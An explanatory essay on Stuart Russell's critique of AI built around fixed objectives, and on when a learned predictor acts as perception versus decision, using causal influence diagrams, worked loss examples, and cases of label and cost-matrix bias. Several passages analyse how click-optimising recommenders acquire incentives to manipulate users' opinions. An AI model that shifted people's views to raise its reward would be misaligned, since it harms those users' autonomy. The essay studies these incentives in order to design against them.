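# The standard model of AI as optimisation of a fixed objective, and the two roles of a learned predictor: perception and decision

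## What does it mean to build AI around a fixed objective?

Most work in artificial intelligence follows one recipe. People decide what a machine should achieve, express it as a quantity to maximise or minimise, and build a machine that looks for the behaviour that does this best. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model. He does not deny that it has served the field well since the 1950s, but in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he called it a dead end. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a more capable machine will pursue the incomplete version more effectively. His usual example is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.

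### The basic terms

The central term is *agent*, which Russell (2022) defines in *If We Succeed* as an entity that perceives and acts. His definition includes people, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. The term does not carry its ordinary English implication that an agent acts on somebody else's behalf.

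A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is colder than the setting on the dial, and otherwise to turn it off. A program that plays Go also has a policy, though nobody could write it out by hand. The *objective* is the quantity that the designers want the policy to make large or small. For the thermostat, it might be the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting. Researchers call the quantity a reward or utility when they want more of it and a cost or loss when they want less, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

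Many modern systems contain a *learned predictor*, a function fitted to data that maps an input to an estimate, often a probability. For example, the input might be a photograph and the output a probability of 0.93 that it shows a dog. The most common way to make such a function is *supervised learning*, in which people collect examples labelled with the right answers and a learning algorithm uses them to produce a function that can label new examples. On the podcast Practical AI in 2020, Russell described the deep-learning version as a giant circuit with billions of adjustable connection strengths, which training adjusts until the circuit outputs the correct label.

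Training of this kind needs a score for how bad each mistake is, such as labelling a photograph of a dog as a cat. A *loss function* assigns a number to every possible pair of true label and predicted label.

In *reinforcement learning*, the program learns from occasional rewards instead of being given the right answers. It tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Russell's example, the designer awards one point for winning a game and none for losing it. The program has to learn from many games which of its moves were good.

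### Three claims inside the standard model

Russell summarises the standard model as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." This contains three claims, that the objective comes from outside the machine, that it does not change, and that the machine acts as though the objective were fully known. All three appear in the preface to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021). Russell and Norvig explain there that earlier editions took the objective to be "supplied by the human designers of the system", and that they no longer assume it is "fixed and known by the AI system".

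Machines have no purposes until people give them one, and people often supply an objective without noticing. Russell's example on Practical AI was TensorFlow, a software library that engineers use to build neural networks. He said that an engineer who gives no thought to the loss function has in effect chosen a uniform one, under which every error is equally bad. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate categories for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which differ slightly in the shape of the ear. A uniform loss penalises confusing those two as heavily as calling a bus an insect. Setting a separate loss for each kind of error would be laborious, since a complete table for about 20,000 categories has about 400 million entries, and Russell said that nobody knows what the numbers should be.

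The objective is fixed for the machine within any one run, though engineers often change it between runs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig describe how engineers in a laboratory or a simulator can easily reset the system, correct the objective and try again. But once a system is at work in the world, its mistakes have effects before anyone resets it.

A machine that is said to know its objective often contains no representation of it. Russell said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020 that this is true of two popular kinds of reinforcement learner. He meant Q-learning, in which the program estimates the long-run reward of each action, and policy search, in which training adjusts the policy directly. In both, training delivers a reward signal and the program's behaviour shifts to get more of it. The objective is therefore "known" only in the sense that nothing inside the program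 represents the possibility that it is wrong, so nothing the program observes can count as evidence that it is.

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell recalls that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a system could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and began using probability to handle both. They mostly still treated the objective as certain, even in problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the wishes of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all matter and nobody knows them at the outset. Russell admits that he cannot see why researchers overlooked uncertainty about the objective, and he proposes making the machine uncertain about that too.

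### From Aristotle to the rational machine

The standard model is much older than computers. Russell traces it to a passage in which Aristotle says that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In Aristotle's example, a doctor takes healing as given and reasons backwards from the cure to whatever would bring it about, and from there to something he or she can do now. If a step is impossible, for instance because it requires money that nobody can get, the doctor looks for another way.

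Aristotle already has the fixed and known end, but not the idea that somebody else chose it, because the doctor's end is the doctor's own. That difference matters a good deal to Russell. He thinks the definition of rationality is reasonable for people, since they are entitled to pursue their own objectives. In his view, the mistake was to apply it unchanged to machines, which have no such entitlement.

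Aristotle also left out chance. Russell gives the example of taking a 2:15 p.m. flight from Paris. He lives about forty-five minutes from the airport and plans to set out at around 11:30. He will probably catch the flight, but a strike or a traffic jam could still make him miss it. Leaving a day early would be safer, but he would have to spend a night in the departure lounge. No plan guarantees success, so a rational traveller has to weigh how likely a plan is to work against the inconvenience of making it more reliable.

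By studying gambling, seventeenth-century French thinkers worked out how to weigh uncertain outcomes. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian and philosopher, proposed in 1662 that people should act to maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 20 percent chance of $10 is worth $2 on average and a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5, so the second bet is better. Somebody who follows this rule over many such bets ends up richer than somebody who does not.

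Maximising expected value can lead to strange choices when the sums are large. Most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble's expected value is one dollar higher. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained this kind of preference in 1738 by distinguishing money from *utility*, the benefit a person gets from it. Utility grows more slowly than money, so the hundredth million adds less than the first. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a certain $10 million, they answered about 50 percent. At those odds the gamble has an expected value of $500 million, fifty times the certain sum.

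Nobody can observe utility directly, and for two centuries it was unclear what justified the concept. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a justification in 1944. They started with a few conditions on preferences, such as transitivity and monotonicity. Transitivity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Monotonicity requires that, between two lotteries with the same two possible prizes, you prefer the one with the better chance of the prize you like more. They then proved that anybody whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses *as if* maximising the expected value of some utility function.

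The "as if" matters because a system can optimise something without representing it, like the reinforcement learners that have no copy of their objective. Shutting an eyelid before a finger reaches the eye is rational, though it involves no calculation. Russell calls the maximising of expected utility "a purely external description of a rational entity". The theorem also doesn't establish where the utility function came from or whether it is a good one to have.

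When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thought, but according to Russell, the definition that prevailed was based on rationality. It says that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. On this definition, perceiving, reasoning and learning count as intelligent insofar as they help the machine act well.

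### The model in formulas

Russell describes the common instances of the standard model in words. Written out, they look like this.

The simplest is search in a world without chance. The designer supplies a starting state s₀, a test for whether a state is a goal, and a cost c for taking each action in each state. The machine then has to choose a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that

minimises c(s₀, a₁) + c(s₁, a₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ), where sₙ is a goal state.

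A route planner in a car works this way. The states are junctions, the actions are stretches of road and the costs are minutes. If one route takes 12 + 9 + 4 = 25 minutes and another takes 10 + 18 = 28, the planner returns the first. It does so even if that route passes a school at closing time, unless someone has included that in the costs. The problem is hard for the machine because there are so many possible sequences of actions, and most of the ingenuity in this branch of AI has gone into finding good ones without checking them all.

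Reinforcement learning deals with worlds in which chance plays a part and rewards arrive over time. The designer supplies a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The machine has to find a policy π that

maximises E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do when the machine follows π. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the fourth step adds 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 to the total. The scale of such problems can be enormous. Methods from economics and operations research typically handle up to a million states, Russell notes, while reinforcement learning has coped with backgammon, which has about 10¹⁹ positions, and with Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

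Adding up rewards like this rests on an assumption that economists call stationarity. Under stationarity, if two possible futures begin with the same event and you prefer one of them, you will still prefer it after the event has happened. It follows that the utility of a whole future is a sum of rewards, possibly discounted. Russell points out that rational agents need not satisfy the assumption, and that it rules out any change in preferences over time, which is contrary to most people's experience. Adding up rewards therefore assumes a fixed objective, whatever reward the designer chooses.

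In supervised learning the designer supplies n examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and a loss function L. The machine has to find a function f that

minimises (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))].

Under the uniform loss, L is 0 for a correct label and 1 for any other, so the average loss is the share of labels that are wrong. For example, 30 wrong labels in 1,000 photographs give an average of 0.03. The machine minimises the average over the training examples because designers can compute it, but this is already a stand-in for what they care about, which is the loss on photographs that nobody has taken yet.

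Other disciplines also optimise a fixed objective, but give it different names. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer jumbo jets and regulate insulin pumps, minimise a cost function that usually measures deviation from the desired behaviour. Statisticians minimise expected loss. Operations researchers usually maximise a sum of rewards, and economists design policies to maximise the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. Russell calls the model a pillar of twentieth-century technology, which seems fair.

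### A textbook that disowns its own framework

Russell did much to establish the model within AI. He and Peter Norvig, a longtime director of research at Google, published the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995, and by the fourth edition they listed more than 1,400 schools that had used it. Russell said on Practical AI that the first three editions "actually kind of solidified that model" by bringing the field's scattered branches into a single framework.

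Russell and Norvig rewrote the opening chapters of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* for the fourth edition. They still credit the standard model with having guided research usefully from the start, but they now judge it "probably not the right model in the long run". They argue that chess and shortest-path problems come with an objective built in, while most real-world tasks do not. The day after the manuscript went to the publisher, Russell told 80,000 Hours that the revised introduction presents the standard model as simply wrong. The printed text is more guarded and keeps the model for cases where people can state the objective in full.

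The rest of the book did not change to match the first chapter. Most of its roughly thousand pages still teach students to build the kind of machine that chapter warns against. In the same interview, Russell conceded that all the technical material still belonged to the old model. The search algorithms assume an exactly known goal and cost function, and the chapters on Markov decision processes, the mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, assume an exactly known reward. *Artificial Intelligence* itself says "almost all", and points to some early results on machines that are uncertain about human objectives. Russell hoped that a fifth edition would have more such results.

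That is awkward, but it does not refute the criticism. The old methods fill the book because they work, and the authors did not yet have replacements for most of them. Still, it raises the question of how much existing practice the criticism condemns, which is hard to answer because the standard model is so broad.

Engineers train an image classifier to minimise its average loss over labelled photographs, and they train a share-trading program to maximise its expected discounted profit. In both cases people supply the objective, it stays the same throughout the run, and the program has no way to account for the possibility that the objective is wrong. Most people would still be more nervous about the trading program, because a better one finds ways of making money that its owners had not thought of, some of which they might have forbidden, while a better classifier just labels more photographs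 correctly.

Russell offers part of an explanation when he advises engineers to consider a system's scope of action, the full set of states into which it could take the world. He considers a Go program relatively safe, though not perfectly safe, if it only moves pieces on a board in a computer's memory. But a system's scope of action depends on what people connect it to. The formulas above would stay the same if a hospital connected the classifier to a drug pump, or if a bank ran the trading program for years on imaginary money.

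## What are the two roles a learned predictor can play?

Before the hospital connects its image classifier to a drug pump, a doctor reads that a scan has a 0.93 probability of showing pneumonia and decides what to do. Once the classifier controls the pump, the same 0.93 releases an antibiotic, so a number that was only a report now directly affects a patient.

A learned predictor plays the *perception role* when its output is a report about the world and its score depends on whether the report is true. It plays the *decision role* when its output is an action that the people or training process behind it selected for how well it serves the designer's objective. Perception in this sense includes estimating whether a borrower will repay a mortgage and forecasting tomorrow's rain, as well as seeing and hearing.

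Large systems usually need both. On Practical AI, Russell said that a self-driving car needs perception, planning to choose a route, forecasting to allow for traffic delays, and speech recognition to deal with the passenger. He called deep learning "one of the pieces", alongside logic, probabilistic reasoning and methods for making sequences of decisions. He said that in the program that beat the world champion at Go, deep learning recognised patterns on the board, and the rest came from reinforcement learning and game-playing techniques that were decades old. In 2022, Russell predicted that designers would return to systems built from separate modules, with deep learning connecting them to raw perceptual data. He admitted that few of his colleagues might agree.

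### How decision theory separates them

Bayesian decision theory applies the rule of maximising expected utility to choices that rest on incomplete evidence. Let o be what the machine observes, s a state that the world might be in, and a an action. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. A learned predictor supplies P(s | o), the probability of each state given the observation. The designer supplies U(a, s), which measures how good it is to take each action in each state. A separate rule then picks the action with the highest total.

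The probabilities don't depend on anyone's preferences and the utilities don't depend on what the camera recorded, so engineers can install a better camera without reconsidering how bad a collision is, or revise the utility of a collision without retraining the detector. The formula assumes that the state is already settled when the machine acts. For example, whether a shape by the road is a pedestrian doesn't depend on what the car does next. If the action helps determine the state, the predictor has to supply P(s | o, a) instead, which is harder to learn.

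Training can produce honest probabilities without any reference to utility. Suppose that an event has a true chance p, that the predictor outputs q, and that the loss is the squared difference between q and what happened, with 1 for the event and 0 for its absence. The average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the predictor's output, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. Engineers can train such a predictor before anyone has decided how to use it.

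### A shape that is probably not a pedestrian

Suppose a car's detector gives a 2 percent chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. Braking has a loss of 1, for the delay and the risk of being hit from behind. Hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the car from hitting a pedestrian.

| | Pedestrian | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 |
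| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |

Driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, while braking costs 1. The car should brake, even though the shape is 98 percent likely to be something else. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected cost of 1,000p, so braking is the better choice whenever p is above 0.1 percent.

Suppose that the detector outputs only the likelier label. When the probability of a pedestrian is 2 percent, it outputs "not a pedestrian", and a planner that treats the label as certain drives on. The detector has made part of the decision, even though it still seems only to perceive. It switches labels at 50 percent, which would be the right threshold for braking only if hitting a pedestrian had a loss of 2, twice the loss from braking. Nobody chose that loss; it resulted from the decision to output a label, much as a uniform loss results from not thinking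 about the loss.

A cleverer planner could allow for the fact that some shapes labelled "not a pedestrian" are pedestrians, but it still could not distinguish the riskier shapes from the rest. Suppose 1,000 shapes have that label, of which 10 have a 2 percent chance of being a pedestrian and 990 have a 0.01 percent chance. If the planner has the probabilities, it brakes for the 10, for a loss of 10, and drives past the 990, for an expected loss of 99, which makes 109 in total. With only the labels, it must treat all 1,000 shapes alike. Braking every time gives a loss of 1,000. Driving on every time is better, but its expected loss is 200 + 99 = 299, nearly three times as high as with the probabilities.

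Engineers could instead make the detector switch labels at 0.1 percent, which gives the right answer as long as braking and driving on are the only options. Suppose they later let the car slow down, which carries a penalty of 0.2 and removes 90 percent of the collision risk. Slowing down is now the best choice between about 0.02 percent and 0.8 percent, and braking is best above that. A yes-or-no label that switches at 0.1 percent doesn't give the planner enough information to choose among the three actions, but a probability works for both sets of actions.

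Russell described a version of this problem on Practical AI. The self-driving cars of 2020 had a built-in rule to stop for a pedestrian in front, he said, but nothing in them represented the fact that people do not want to be injured. In the formula's terms, they had a report and a response but no U. In his view, this makes the cars brittle, because they cannot work out which action is worse in a situation that the rule does not cover.

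### One network in two systems

A news company trains a network to estimate the probability that a given reader will click on a given headline. For one reader, it estimates 4 percent for headline A and 7 percent for headline B. At first, an analyst copies these numbers into a monthly report. Then an engineer adds a line of code that puts the headline with the highest estimate at the top of the reader's page. The network and its outputs have not changed, but the outputs now determine which headline the reader sees first.

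The line of code is a complete decision rule. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected utility of showing headline B is 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0 = 0.07. This equals the predicted click probability, so it is easy to miss that somebody has chosen an objective. If the editors decided that a click on A was worth 2, because A leads to a careful investigation and B to a rumour, A would have the higher expected utility, 0.08 against 0.07, with the same predictions.

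A predictor's role therefore depends on the system that uses it, not on the network itself. Russell draws a slightly different distinction on Practical AI when he discusses social media. He says that a supervised learning algorithm will, roughly speaking, learn what people want, while a reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to manipulate people into wanting something else. This distinction between training methods matters a good deal, but engineers can also let a supervised predictor choose what appears on the page, and its choices then affect readers even though nobody trained it to take those effects into account.

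### A test for the role

The way a predictor's output is scored shows which role it plays. In perception, the score compares the output with a fact that the output cannot affect, as when a rain forecast is checked against the weather. In decision, the score depends on what follows from the output. A chess move, for example, is scored by the rest of the game, which the move helps to shape.

The test applies to each output separately. In the news company's system, the 7 percent prediction is a report, because it is scored against a log of old clicks that no new prediction can alter. Placing the headline at the top of the page is an action, because it is scored on the clicks it causes. The same network produces both outputs within a few milliseconds.

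*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise using *causal influence diagrams*, which are sets of nodes connected by arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for the output that training selects, a utility node stands for the score, and the remaining nodes stand for facts about the world. Most arrows mean that one thing influences another, but an arrow into a decision node means that the system has that piece of information when it produces its output. Despite the name, a prediction also gets a decision node, because training selects predictions as well as actions. The predictor's role depends on where the arrows from that node lead.

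Their example of a predictor is a hypothetical university that estimates the grades of new students:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision node and accuracy is the utility node. Arrows run into the predicted grade from the inputs, which are the student's high school and gender. The only arrow out of the predicted grade goes directly to accuracy, so the choice of prediction cannot raise accuracy by changing the student's education or actual grade.

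For the decision role, they use a system that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks:

posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

A second arrow runs from the posts directly to the clicks, since people click on posts that suit them. The system chooses the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can raise the score by suiting the user or by changing the user.

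Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about such paths for diagrams with a single decision. A diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on some fact X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → X → utility

The definition of the incentive compares the system's expected utility under an optimal policy with what it would be if X took the value that some other output would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. For the recommender, this compares the normal click rate with how often the user would click on the usual posts if a different post had shaped their opinions. If the two rates differ under every optimal policy, influencing opinions is a means of getting clicks.

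This gives an exact version of the test. An output plays the decision role if there is a path from it, through some fact about the world, to its score, and the perception role otherwise. Drawing the user's click and the score that counts clicks as separate nodes helps to apply the test consistently, because a click is a fact about the world as well as something the company rewards. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had already used a similar path criterion to separate the uses of question-answering systems that create bad incentives from those that don't.

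A predictor can play the perception role and still be unfair. In the university's diagram, race affects which high school a student attended, and the high school is informative about the student's education. The most accurate prediction therefore changes with race, but not with gender, which is unrelated to grades in this example. Withholding the high school from the predictor removes the influence of race, but also any accuracy the high school provided.

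The diagram is also only as accurate as the knowledge of the person who draws it. The university wants to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. While engineers train the predictor on the records of past students, the grades are already fixed, so the diagram is correct. Once the predictions determine admissions, an applicant with a low prediction may never receive a university grade, and the diagram needs an arrow from the prediction to the grade. Even a correct diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

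### What would happen if the output had different effects?

Their remedy for the recommender shows how much can depend on details that a diagram leaves out. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The path through influenced opinions then disappears, because changing the user no longer changes the score.

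Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. Engineers commonly fit such models to past clicks by people who had already seen earlier recommendations. If posts swayed people's opinions differently, the data would be different, so the system would predict different clicks and learn to show different posts. The recommender would still be adapting to the way it influences people. Everitt and colleagues had warned against building these changes of opinion into the predictions, and had suggested predicting how many clicks each post would get if the company offered it on its own. But their diagram is the same whether or not the engineers follow that advice.

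Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, therefore base their analysis on experiments. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

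Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slides the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse had enough trials to learn this, it would head left. It would also change direction if the ice usually made it slide the wrong way. But if its position stopped affecting whether it got cheese, it would have no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese.

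The same experiment can be run on a learned predictor by changing what its output does to the world, retraining it, and checking whether the output changes. If a newspaper moves the rain forecast to its front page, more people will carry umbrellas, but the rain won't change, so a retrained forecaster will produce the same numbers. But if angry posts stopped making people click more, a retrained recommender would show fewer of them.

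The process of training a rain forecaster also counts as an agent, in a thin sense, because its forecasts would change if engineers changed how they score forecasts. The definition alone therefore does not separate the two roles, which differ in which changes the system adapts to. Kenton and colleagues suggest using adaptation in this way to test whether a system is trying to influence a particular variable.

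The retraining is essential to the experiment. A thermostat would keep switching a heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this definition, although it is one by Russell's broader definition. The thermostat together with its designers does qualify, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. The same goes for most systems produced by reinforcement learning, since the policy is frozen once training stops and only the training process adapts.

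A test of a component therefore has to examine how the component was selected. Suppose the news company trains ten click predictors on the same log of old clicks, puts each in charge of the page for a month, and keeps the one that brought in the most clicks. The company trained each network only to be accurate, but it chose between them by their effects on readers. If one of them got the most clicks by making readers angry, the company kept that one. An engineer who looked only at the loss function would miss this selection effect.

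The answer also depends on how much of the world the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "decision" and "utility" are relative to the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves out the real utility but includes its causes, their method labels the causes as utilities. For the news company, a diagram that ends at the analyst's screen shows a predictor that only reports. If the analyst always publishes whichever headline has the highest number, a diagram that includes the website shows the predictor choosing headlines and the analyst passing them on. A human between the output and the world keeps the predictor in the perception role only if the human sometimes does something other than follow the output.

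### World models, value functions and imitation

A *world model* predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that use such a model to simulate the likely results of different policies, and then evaluate those results with a reward function. The world model is in the perception role, because it is scored on how well its predictions match what happened after actions the machine actually took. The planner that compares the simulated futures is in the decision role.

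The two roles are fairly distinct, but planning tends to favour plans that the world model overestimates. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimates contain small random errors, the planner will pick the plan that the model overestimates most. The model can therefore be right on average and still be badly wrong about the plan the machine carries out.

Cleanly separating perception from decision does not make the whole system a perceiver. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler in which one service provides a world model, another makes plans and a third makes decisions. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but the collection can be very capable and acts on the world as a whole.

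A *value function* is harder to classify. It estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and training compares that estimate with the reward, so it looks like a predictor. But its estimate is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. For the shape ahead of the car, it would output an expected cost of 20 for driving on and 1 for braking, but not the 2 percent probability. If the designers later decided that a collision should cost 10,000, they would have to retrain the value function, whereas they could reuse the pedestrian detector because it keeps probabilities separate from costs. Reward models, which predict how people will rate a language model's answers, also have a value judgement built into what they predict.

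Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design called actor-critic, in which the actor picks the action and the critic is a value function. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is that estimate. This is the squared loss again, so the critic seems to be optimised only for accuracy, and the actor only for choosing actions the critic rates highly. Neither is optimised directly for changing the world to get more reward, but together they plainly do that.

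This case once cast doubt on the diagram method. In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that a seemingly reasonable diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. By the path test, that diagram contains no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, which is wrong. Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is mistaken because the actor also adapts. A correct diagram needs two agents, and the theorem covers only diagrams with one. Alternatively, the modeller can draw the actor and critic as a single unit, and the diagram then correctly shows the missing incentive. The critic's score makes it look like perception, but the critic is part of a system in the decision role, so the modeller should test that whole system.

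*Imitation* has the opposite problem. Suppose that engineers record what human drivers do in thousands of situations and train a network to predict the driver's next action. The training score compares the network's output with what the driver had already done, which the output cannot affect, so by the test this is perception. The engineers then connect the output to the steering wheel and the brakes, so every prediction becomes an action.

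Everitt and colleagues give supervised learning and act-based agents the same diagram, in which the output has no influence on the right answer. They add that a system trained this way keeps behaving as if that were true after deployment, whether or not it is. Training therefore gives an imitator no incentive to manipulate other road users, or to do anything else for the sake of its effects. But the imitator also copies its teachers' faults, such as tailgating.

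The rewiring experiment shows that an imitator's apparent purpose comes from the people it imitates. If the steering is reversed, so that turning the wheel left sends the car right, a network retrained on the old recordings will still turn the wheel left for a left-hand bend, and the car will leave the road. If the network is retrained on new recordings of drivers who have had time to get used to the reversed wheel, it will turn the wheel the correct way, because it copies what those drivers learned to do.

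## What can go wrong in a module that only perceives?

A module that only perceives still has an objective, its loss function, and people choose both this and its training examples. The designer can misjudge how bad each kind of error is, train the module to predict something other than what people want to know, or choose examples that differ from those it will process in use.

### The cost of each error

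A *cost matrix* is a loss function written as a table, with a loss for each pair of true and predicted labels. In 2015, a Black software developer tweeted that Google Photos, which labels pictures automatically, had labelled photographs of him and a friend as gorillas. Russell discusses the case in *Human Compatible* and thinks Google's algorithm almost certainly had a uniform cost matrix, so that in training, calling a person a gorilla incurred the same loss as confusing two breeds of terrier.

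This is his inference, and he admits that it is unclear exactly how the error came about. It fits the usual practice. According to *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (2020), classification losses seldom reflect that a sheepdog is more like a poodle than like a skyscraper. But a shortage of photographs of Black people in the training data could have led to the same error. Both explanations may be true, since the data affect how much probability the network gives to each label, and the loss assigned to each kind of error affects what the program does when the network is unsure.

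Here is a cost matrix for two labels, with the option of leaving a photograph unlabelled. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Photo shows a person | Photo shows a gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 0 | 1 |
| "Gorilla" | 10,000 | 0 |
| No label | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the network gives a photograph a 60 percent chance of showing a gorilla and a 40 percent chance of showing a person. Under a uniform loss, "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.4 and "person" has an expected loss of 0.6, so the program prints "gorilla". Under this matrix, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 for "gorilla", 0.6 for "person" and 0.1 for giving no label, so the program prints nothing. It would print "gorilla" only if the chance of a person were below one in 100,000.

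Few people would trust a network's probabilities at that level, so in practice the label would go unused. Google Photos also stopped using the label. Slashdot's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, an extract from a 2018 Wired report by Tom Simonite, reports that one of Google's fixes was to delete gorillas and some other primates from the service's vocabulary. That works like an infinite loss in the "gorilla" row, so the service can no longer label a real gorilla.

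In the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) suggests a less drastic remedy. The program would treat the cost matrix as uncertain, label the photographs that are safe to label, answer "don't know" for the others and ask people for more guidance.

Like the pedestrian detector, a program that shows only the most likely label treats all errors as equally bad, whatever loss its network was trained with.

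### Predicting spending instead of illness

Even when its errors are weighted sensibly, a module can accurately predict the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs so they can offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile were automatically candidates for the extra help, while candidacy for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended on their doctor's opinion.

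Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital and found that Black and White patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients.

The disparity arose because the program's target was each patient's future cost, but hospitals and insurers used its predictions to measure need. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The program could therefore correctly predict low spending for a very sick patient. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

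An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. The remedy was to change the label, for example to the number of active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, which made the predictions much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). They had examined one algorithm at one medical centre, so the gap may be larger or smaller at other hospitals. The same problem can arise wherever the target understates one group's needs.

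Later research has made such targets easier to detect. The 2025 study used AEquity, a method that compares how readily a model learns the data of different groups. A sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, made up 3 percent of the available records and was enough to identify the least biased of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method can find a better target only if someone has already recorded it.

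*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved that when a predictor's target is badly chosen, extra information can make its predictions a worse guide to what the target was meant to measure. Engineers often add information to improve a predictor, so this can easily happen by accident. Suppose two patients each cost their insurer $5,000 last year, and one of them lives three hours from the nearest hospital. She is probably the sicker of the two, because people who live that far away tend to go to hospital only when they have to. But the distance will probably keep her spending down next year as well. A model that knows her address will therefore predict lower spending and give her a lower priority for help.

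In symbols, let Y be the true outcome, here the patient's need, and let D be the amount by which the extra information changes the prediction of spending. Adding the information changes the mean squared error in predicting need by

E[D²] − 2E[D × Y].

The first term is never negative. If the information lowers predictions for people whose need is high, E[D × Y] is negative, and both terms add to the error. From this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simple rule for predictions that are linear in the new information. The rule is that engineers should leave the information out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

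The rule is hard to apply because it requires some knowledge of the true outcome. The main example is predicting crime from arrest records. In a heavily policed district, fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests, so information about the district can improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of crime. But nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so the analysis of 25,918 real felony cases used simulated offending under a range of assumptions.

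### Honest probabilities

A predictor is *calibrated* if the events it gives a certain probability happen that often. For instance, 93 percent of the scans given a 0.93 should show pneumonia.

A calibrated predictor can still be useless. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays, 0.3 percent of which showed pneumonia. A program that gave every one of those X-rays a 0.3 percent chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated, but doctors could not use it to tell which patients were more likely to have the disease. A calibrated predictor can also be badly wrong in single cases, because its errors may cancel out on average. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a safety expert at Bosch, gives the example of a network that rates an object as 83 percent likely to be a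 pedestrian in one video frame and 26 percent likely in the next, almost identical frame.

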